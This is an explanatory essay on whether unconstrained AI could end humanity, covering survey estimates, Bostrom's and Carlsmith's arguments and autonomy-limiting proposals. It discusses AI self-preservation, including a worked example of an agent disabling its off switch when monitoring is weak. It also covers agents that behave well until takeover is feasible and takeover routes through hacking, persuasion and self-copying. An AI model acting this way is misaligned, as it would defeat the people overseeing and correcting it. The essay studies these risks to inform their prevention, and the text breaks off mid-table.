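# Could Unconstrained AI End Humanity, and Would That Be a Natural Outcome of Evolution?

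## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people could cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control of its future. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the danger at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

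Some writers also argue that machines replacing people is the next step of evolution, because AI systems compete for users and money, and developers copy and modify the successful ones. Critics answer that people decide what to build and how much freedom to give it.

### Three claims that come apart

Calling an outcome "natural" can mean that it happens when nobody interferes, that it is bound to happen, or that it is right. Each meaning goes with a different claim about AI. The conditional claim is that AI developed without constraints could end humanity. The inevitability claim is that this will happen whatever people choose. The approval claim is that people should welcome it.

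The inevitability claim implies the conditional one, because an outcome that happens whatever people choose will also happen if they choose no constraints. The conditional claim does not imply inevitability. Measles could kill many children in an unvaccinated town, but it does not follow that it could do so in a town with a vaccination programme. Approving of an outcome is also separate from expecting it. Someone can think the end of humanity unavoidable and grieve over it, or hope for a world of machines and doubt that it will ever come.

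People in the debate combine these claims differently. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems, and he wants people to prevent this. In November 2026 he called for a pause in training the most advanced models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", but his objection concerns what intervention would require and does not address the conditional claim. Müller and colleagues, who study AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution, also warn of the danger and call for controls. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state a conditional claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want governments to make sure that nobody does. The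 computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, expects AI to succeed humans as the dominant intelligence on Earth and thinks people should accept this gladly. The philosopher Maarten Boudry grants that AI shaped by blind selection could become dangerous, but denies that AI has to develop that way.

| | Unconstrained AI could end humanity | It will happen whatever people choose | People should welcome it |
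|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Yes | No, calls for intervention | No |
| Müller and colleagues | Yes | No, call for intervention | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No, call for intervention | No |
| Sutton | Implied by his forecast, though he sees succession and no catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
| Boudry | Yes, in a limited form | No | Does not argue for it |

The claims also need different evidence. An experiment in which an AI system resists being switched off is relevant to the conditional claim. The history of arms control is relevant to the claim of inevitability because it shows what people have managed to restrain. Whether to approve of the outcome is a question of values, which no experiment or forecast can settle alone.

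### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes more than extinction because people could survive and still permanently lose any say in what happens to them.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to think far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition concerns only ability, so it does not require consciousness. It excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else.

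Autonomy is the degree to which an AI system acts without a person approving its steps. Ability and autonomy can vary separately. A chess engine defeats every grandmaster but has almost no autonomy. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and even a mediocre one may run for hours with nobody watching. Unconstrained AI is AI that runs without constraints such as human approval of important actions, a working off switch, and limits on computing power or on a system's ability to copy itself.

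Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. In an example of misalignment from Brookings, developers trained an agent to collect as many points as possible in a computer race, expecting this to teach it to win. The agent found that it could collect points by going in circles, and never tried to finish quickly. Alignment is always with somebody's intentions, so a system perfectly aligned with a murderer's intentions is still dangerous.

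Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants because of those traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out its conditions in 1970:

- Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: some variants leave more descendants than others because of those differences.
- Heredity: descendants resemble the parents they came from.

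Fitness here means how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with others. It has nothing to do with health or merit.

Dandelions in a mown lawn meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Some plants flower on tall stalks and others close to the ground. The mower cuts off the tall flowers before they can seed but passes over the short ones, and the seeds of short plants mostly grow into short plants. After some years of regular mowing, short dandelions fill the lawn, even though the gardener wanted no dandelions. This would stop if any one of the conditions failed. For example, if height depended only on the soil, the seeds of the short plants would grow into the same mix of tall and short plants in every generation, despite the mowing.

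The conditions do not include genes, cells or living tissue, so biologists can ask whether computer programs satisfy them. The conditions do not include progress either. The short dandelions, for example, are better only at surviving a mower.

### The public dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a wide public on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his case that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call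 it fake. In his account, researchers who see the hazard carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10% in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the calls for restraint by saying that America cannot pause because China will not. His answer comes close to the inevitability claim, but it rests on a prediction about one other government. In July, 1,171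 employees of leading AI companies had already asked Washington, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support international work on the tools for slowing everyone together.

The sceptical replies attack different parts of the argument. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, holds that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people misusing AI are the greater danger. His reply assumes that intelligence brings good values, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky deny. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and profits from a story in which technical advance resembles "an inevitable law of nature". The charge fits Bessent better than Coxon, who left because he thinks the race is a decision that private companies should not make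 alone. Brookings argued in 2025 that the matter could wait because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at a technician's level, but by September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern". Survey evidence supports the sceptics more strongly. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest such sample, and found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. However, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer poll in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

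### What the probabilities can and cannot show

Hubinger's 10% is one man's judgment. The best-known attempt to collect such judgments systematically dates from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 researchers who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The answers varied too widely for the 5% median to represent a consensus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%.

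One objection is that the wording of the questions produced the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that they presuppose an existential risk, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the survey was asked two differently worded questions about the subject, and that the median was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other. This answers the worry about any single phrase well, but it does less to answer the broader complaint of O'Donovan and colleagues, who think that asking researchers for a probability at all treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

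Their own survey asked for each person's greatest worry rather than for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, of whom 7.6% responded, and they sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%. Adding related fears about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) would bring the total to 10.4% at most, since one answer could count under several headings. These results do not contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The answers show researchers' priorities two years before the events of September 2026.

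Expertise does not settle the disagreement either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is the field's half-joking name for these estimates.) Reading the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Kauk also notes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, differ from those of specialists by roughly a factor of ten.

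These numbers can't be checked against past cases. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Humanity has only one future, and its survival to 2036 would be compatible with both Hubinger's estimate and an estimate of zero. The numbers also depend on what "doom" means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that definitions vary between extinction and disempowerment, lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, and lists Hendrycks at 20% in 2021 and 80% in 2023. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks they were probably repeating published human estimates. People who read each other's estimates may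 also repeat them.

The surveys show that the conditional claim is not a fringe opinion among those who build the technology. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Even if these estimates are guesses, they are far above the risk an airline would accept for a flight.

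Yet most of these estimates do not measure the conditional claim itself. They mix the danger of unconstrained AI with a guess about whether people will constrain it. Write E for an existential catastrophe from AI and U for the case in which people build advanced AI without effective constraints. Then

P(E) = P(U) × P(E given U) + P(not U) × P(E given not U).

Suppose that effective constraints remove the danger, so that the last term is zero. One forecaster thinks unconstrained AI would have a 50% chance of ending humanity but sees only a 20% chance that people will allow it. Another is certain that nobody will constrain AI and puts the danger at 10%. Both report an overall risk of 10%, but they disagree about how dangerous unconstrained AI would be and how likely people are to constrain it, and both questions matter for policy. The wording of a question can push respondents towards one quantity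 or the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who were asked a version of the 2023 question with an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. The paper lists that addition as one likely reason for the gap from the 2023 result, along with the self-selected audience and two years of AI progress, but its data cannot show how much each contributed.

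A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it, so people who give that estimate are not calling extinction inevitable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%, but even that is a forecast of what people will do as well as of what machines could do, and he campaigns to change what people do.

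## The philosophical case that unconstrained AI could end humanity

The argument for the conditional claim is older than the AI systems that now worry people. Its parts come from different writers, and together they run as follows:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including goals that leave no room for human welfare.
3. For most final goals, it helps to stay in operation and to gain resources.
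4. An agent far more capable than people could prevail over those who tried to stop it.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence that people run without constraints could drive humanity extinct.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. For somebody who saves money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal. When writers say an AI system has a goal, they mean that it chooses actions based on what they lead to, as a chess program chooses moves that lead towards checkmate, and this does not require the system to feel anything.

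Good gave the reasoning for the first premise in 1965, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did the same for the third in 2008. Bostrom added the second and combined them in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book and expect any superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone. The premises above support only the claim that unconstrained AI could end humanity. How likely that is depends on how people build AI and what they do when it goes wrong.

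### Whether people can build a superintelligence

Good expected an intelligence explosion because designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) quotes the passage and points out that Good was already concerned with control.

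Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, adds a physical reason to think AI could surpass human intelligence in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A modern chip completes about two billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Speed alone does not make a system intelligent, but these figures make it unlikely that human brains are close to the best that physics allows.

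Some critics doubt that "more intelligent than humans" means anything definite. Learning, reasoning, language and creativity are different capacities, and they may not add up to one quantity that a machine could have more of. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives two replies. The first, from Bostrom, is to imagine a mind that has the same thoughts as a person but a trillion times faster. The second is that the danger does not require superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human ability could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. The second reply is better because it doesn't require ranking minds on a single scale. The danger depends on whether AI systems, alone or together, outdo people at the activities that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith bases his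 version of the argument on abilities like these.

Good's feedback loop is less certain than the possibility of superintelligence. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) objected that nobody had confirmed it empirically and that no existing design could improve itself unaided. Part of the loop has since appeared. Estep reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People still directed and reviewed the work, and Anthropic said it had not reached full self-improvement. Even a complete loop could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

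### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. The same knowledge of chemistry can serve a doctor or a poisoner. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, and it does not start trying to win even if it learns what people mean by "good". Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into paperclips without any malice towards people.

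Franzen believes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity, which contradicts this thesis. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who also does not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". One possible reason for this view is that any mind clever enough to find moral truths would act on them, but Carlsmith rejects this. Another is that intelligent agents learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but thinks it unwise to rely on. Cooperation benefits an agent when the other side can reward or punish it, and people could do little to reward or punish an AI far more powerful than they are.

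However, the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The intelligent systems that people actually build might still tend to have decent goals. Showing that bad goals are likely requires a claim about how people make AI.

Russell makes this claim with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. His wish left out most of what he cared about, and developers who write down a goal for an AI system can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern developers are in a worse position than Midas because they do not write down the goal at all. In El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's summary of the book, programmers once wrote software by hand and could read every line, whereas they now "cultivate" a model by exposing it to enormous amounts of text.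 Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well on its training examples. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a situation that the training left out.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane answer that a model's obscurity is not evidence of a hidden strategy. They are right, but that obscurity also prevents developers from ruling one out. Estep's reply is more reassuring. He argues that language models absorb human values by learning from human writing, and he cites evidence that the best models already share those values to a large degree. This distinguishes them from the paperclip maker. But human writing also records a great deal of greed and conquest, and Estep himself says that developers still have to choose which human values to instil.

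### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would show the same "basic drives". Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, preferring to speak of values because "drive" suggests desire. In Estep's list, the shared sub-goals are:

- Self-preservation: an agent that somebody has switched off cannot achieve its goal. In Russell's words, "you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead".
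- Goal preservation: an agent that somebody has given a new goal will no longer work towards the old one. For a similar reason, a parent would refuse a pill that removed all love for their children.
- Self-improvement: a more intelligent agent makes better decisions.
- Better technology: improved hardware and software get more out of the same resources.
- Resources: energy, computing power and raw materials are useful for almost any project.

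An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch almost regardless of its goal. Suppose an agent completes its task 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Disabling the off switch raises this to 90%, whether the task is to cure a disease or to make paperclips. But if the operators watch for tampering, have a 50% chance of catching it, and shut down any agent they catch, an agent that tampers succeeds only 45% of the time, so it does better to leave the switch alone.

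The pressure towards self-preservation therefore depends on the agent's constraints as well as its goal. Monitoring reduces this pressure only while the agent has a substantial chance of being caught. Carlsmith warns that an agent with long-term goals might behave well for years, then change course once it could expect to succeed. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but AI differs from other dangerous technologies because it could actively work against the people trying to contain it.

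Bostrom claims that these sub-goals are useful for a wide range of goals and situations, but not for all of them. An AI that only has to finish one sum and then stop gains nothing from acquiring more resources. The argument is strongest for agents with large, open-ended tasks, which are also the agents that companies would most like to sell.

### Whether language models have a final goal at all

Estep raises the most direct objection to applying this reasoning to current AI. Omohundro and Bostrom derived self-preservation from the one fixed final goal they assumed an agent would have. The leading AI systems are language models, which he argues have no such goal. A model works for a while on each of the aims that millions of users bring to it, and so holds goals "as a river contains water". If no goal lasts, the model has none that it needs to survive to achieve. He thinks models that resisted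 being switched off in tests were imitating the human behaviour in their training data.

The objection works well against the paperclip story, in which a single goal governs an AI forever, but less well against agents with long tasks. An agent that has to keep a company's website running for a year has a goal for that year, and it would fail if it were switched off in March. Carlsmith anticipated this in 2021 by defining planning agents to include systems that have no objective until someone gives them a task. Estep also accepts that a military order to win a battle might act as the equivalent of a final goal. He is reassured that most of the computing power behind the leading models goes to other work, but one sufficiently capable agent could do great harm with the rest.

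Imitation is not much of a safeguard either. If a model resists shutdown because people in novels resist death, its operators still have to deal with that resistance. Developers could change the training data, but knowing the cause does not remove the danger. Estep himself takes the risk of extinction seriously, though he expects people to hand over control gradually rather than have a machine seize it.

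### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the possibility that people will end up in the same position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

Carlsmith finds this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A human who grew up without education would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human power comes partly from accumulated culture and technology. The most important difference is that the apes did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they make AI. The comparison therefore fits best where people do not use that control.

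*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, disputes the comparison from biology, arguing that superior intelligence does not decide which species die out. In the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This refutes the idea that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones, but it offers little reassurance about AI. The plants did their damage without competing with other species or targeting them, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could do the same.

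Their other argument is that AI physically depends on people. AI systems run on electricity and chips, and people dig the mines, staff the ships and build the power stations. A superintelligence would know this, so it would protect humanity as people protect the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy. People can stop at each step towards such an economy, and at each decision to give AI control of weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly said "don't build one" to anyone who fears an all-powerful doomsday computer.

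Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before the arrival of a superintelligence and those after it. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence could earn money on the financial markets, persuade people to work for it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that an off switch may be hard to use. Society could hardly switch off Facebook even if it decided that Facebook did more harm than good, because too many people and businesses depend on it. He also notes that the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to launch nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were killed, so at least one government has already passed the checkpoint on weapons.

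Given these replies, people cannot rely on the later checkpoints, though the checkpoints may still be useful. Swoboda and colleagues derive much of the AI's power from the definition of superintelligence, since an AI that exceeds people at everything also exceeds them at persuasion and hacking. But an AI that meets this definition would not automatically have factories, and Carlsmith points out that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and experiments that take time. Physical limits would probably slow a takeover, which helps if people notice and act. Dependence on human labour also protects people only while it lasts, and an AI could cooperate until robots had taken over the work.

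The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Swoboda and colleagues consider it the most promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. They doubt that people will do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. These are obstacles to human cooperation, not facts about what machines can do, and people have sometimes overcome such obstacles.

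### From conflict to extinction

Even an AI that had defeated humanity would need some reason to kill everyone. The usual answer, which Carlsmith gives, is that destroying people could be useful even to an AI that did not hate them, because they might threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. It might also destroy what people need to live, such as clean air or farmland, by using it for something else.

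Humanity could also survive an unconstrained AI. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that seizes the Earth and leaves people in something like a wildlife refuge, one that lets them escape to other planets, and one that cares only about obscure mathematics. They doubt that AI would stay indifferent, because an AI that left people alone would be useless to them, and companies would go back to developing one they could exploit. Estep thinks that a superintelligence with no rivals left would need only a modest defence and would have no reason to expand. He makes exceptions for an AI that saw people as a threat or whose needs made the Earth uninhabitable.

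Whether Estep is right depends on the earlier dispute about final goals. An AI whose only goal is its own safety can stop acquiring resources once it is safe, but more resources will always help an AI that aims to make as many paperclips or prove as many theorems as possible, even after it is safe.

The step from defeat to extinction is therefore weaker than the step from conflict to defeat. How much this matters depends on the definition of existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues restrict the term to extinction, while the broader definition also covers a future in which people survive in a refuge they can never leave. The argument supports a risk of permanent disempowerment more firmly than it supports extinction, the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

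### Misuse by people

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2025 that people misusing AI are a more serious danger than AI with goals of its own, and Franzen agrees. This view is simpler because it requires no theory about what machines will pursue, only people with terrible goals, and there have been many of them throughout history.

Nielsen replies that both dangers come from the power a superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever directs it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a pandemic virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, made the nerve gas sarin and released it several times. Its attacks killed dozens of people, but it lacked the skill to bring about the apocalypse its leaders wanted. A superintelligence could supply that skill. The example draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world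 hypothesis", the possibility that nature allows some cheap, easily made technology that could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of such a technology today, but if one is possible, AI that speeds up science would also speed up its discovery.

If Nielsen is right, misuse is another way for unconstrained AI to end humanity, so it does not count against the conditional claim. But it changes which constraints matter. Making an AI obey its user does not protect people from a user who wants to kill them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen thinks alignment research may even have increased the danger by turning awkward chatbots into popular products, which drew money into the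 AI race.

Huemer's comparison still helps in deciding where to put effort, since misuse can begin with weaker systems than a takeover would require. But most people who misuse power intend to survive and enjoy it. Misuse may therefore be the more likely cause of a catastrophe but not of extinction.

### Where constraints enter the argument

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity could survive. They describe four possibilities: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard; people ban it; powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity; or people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals. They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, so disaster happens only if all four fail. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the chance that all four fail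 would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

Only the first layer is outside human control. The others are a ban, alignment and oversight, which the original argument leaves out. Superintelligence may be possible whether or not anybody restrains it, but the claim that somebody will build it depends on there being no effective ban. The orthogonality thesis is true or false regardless of policy, but the claim that a deployed AI will have harmful goals depends on alignment having failed. Instrumental convergence describes what would be useful to an agent, but oversight can change whether the agent gains by acting on it. The claim that AI would prevail rests on the strongest assumption, which is that the AI has access to money, networks and machines and that people have no working means of stopping it.

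But constraints would have to be very reliable, because Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with survival over thousands of years, and small risks accumulate. An oversight system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's version of the argument, from April 2021, concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at powerful activities, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He estimated the probability that each of its six premises would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

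| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
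| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Lowering only the probability of strong incentives, from 80% to 20%, gives 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 1.3%. Laws that made such systems unprofitable could weaken the incentives in this way without changing what machines can do.

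Carlsmith did not give this example. His doubt about incentives was that simpler, more specialised software might do the same work as planning systems. Elsewhere, he thought that regulation and legal liability could make unsafe systems less attractive to deploy, that smaller accidents could prompt people to act before the damage reached $1 trillion, and that the world might still "get its act together" after that. If such responses halved both the chance of trillion-dollar damage and the chance that it grows into permanent disempowerment, the total would again be 1.3%.

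The premises can affect one another. If laws drove away all but the most reckless developers, fewer people would build these systems, but those who did might be more likely to cause a disaster. The risk would then fall by less than multiplying the premises' probabilities suggests.

The table also helps separate the danger of the machines from the chance that people build them. If the first three premises are true, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 25%. This is closer to the conditional claim than the headline figure of 5% is, though it still allows for some human resistance.

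Carlsmith did not trust the exact result. He got totals from about 1% to about 40% by using lower or higher guesses for each premise, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Splitting a prediction into many steps can also push the total down, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. To check for this, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he knew the earlier answer and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

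In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gives no new figures for the separate premises. The new total alone does not show whether he had become more pessimistic about building safe systems or about people containing the damage. Raising the probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 80% would double the total, and so would raising the probability that people fail to contain the damage by the same amount.

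## The claim that the danger comes from autonomy that people grant

Carlsmith's calculation concerns AI systems that make plans and carry them out, and leaves out systems that only answer questions, however clever the answers. Several researchers conclude from this distinction that intelligence becomes dangerous mainly when people also give it the freedom to act, and that people could withhold much of that freedom and still keep most of the benefits of AI.

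This claim holds only if autonomy can be separated from ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a choice designers make, whatever the system can do. They sort agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could book a holiday with the user in any of these roles. An operator picks the flights and asks for help with details, an approver only confirms the payment, and an observer reads afterwards what the agent has booked. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify agents, concludes that tests of ability are therefore not enough, and that evaluators should also measure how much an agent involves its user.

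### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives a detailed version of the claim. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He looks at three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system is strong in intelligence, for example, if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He thinks people can manage systems that are strong in two of these properties, but only with a lot of effort.

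| Properties it has | Property it lacks | Example | What keeps it manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and generality | Intelligence | A personal assistant that runs many kinds of errand but has limited ability | Its users can outthink it |
| Autonomy and intelligence | Generality | A self-driving car | It can only drive |
| Generality and intelligence | Autonomy | A highly capable system that answers questions on any subject | A person decides whether to act on the answers |

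He objects to combining all three at a high level. Such an AI could do a whole job as a human employee does, so it could replace people instead of helping them. In March 2025 he wrote that only humans had this combination. He concedes that people might manage autonomous AI at the level of human experts, since they already manage human experts. But that AI could design better versions of itself, and he does not think anybody could control the result. He compares humanity first to a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does, and then to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws ordered everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow what they were doing.

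The comparison omits that people make AI systems and can test them before giving them any power, whereas the fern had no part in choosing or training the company's staff. Aguirre admits that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics.

He would regulate AI systems according to how many of the three properties they are strong in. A developer would have to register a system strong in two before training it, and pass independent audits before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, the government would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and the system would need an off switch that nobody could remove. Its developers would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if they had not been careless. He would ban any model that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, unless countries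 agreed to raise the limit.

So he would withhold the third property from any system that already has the other two. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he admits that cures for diseases would then take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that humanity can wait, because almost everyone will still benefit if safe AI comes later, while rushing could kill everyone. People who die of those diseases in the meantime will not benefit, so the argument works only if the risk from rushing is large.

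A more serious difficulty, which Aguirre acknowledges in a note, is that increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others. He adds that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His example of a task with 20 steps, all of which have to go right, helps explain why. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 12% of such tasks, so nobody would leave it unsupervised. At 97% it completes 54%, and at 99.5% about 90%. Improving the system's accuracy therefore gives users a good reason to stop supervising it, even if its designers change nothing else. Aguirre's rules allow for this by counting a passive system as autonomous if somebody could easily turn it into an agent, which would include the language models behind today's coding agents.

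### Where to stop on a scale of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places the limit on agent autonomy at a particular technical step. (The lead author is Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, not the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.) The paper describes five levels of agent, ranked by how much the model controls the running of the program around it.

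| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to feed into it | What the program does overall |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, how to do it and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
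| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, beyond the original request |

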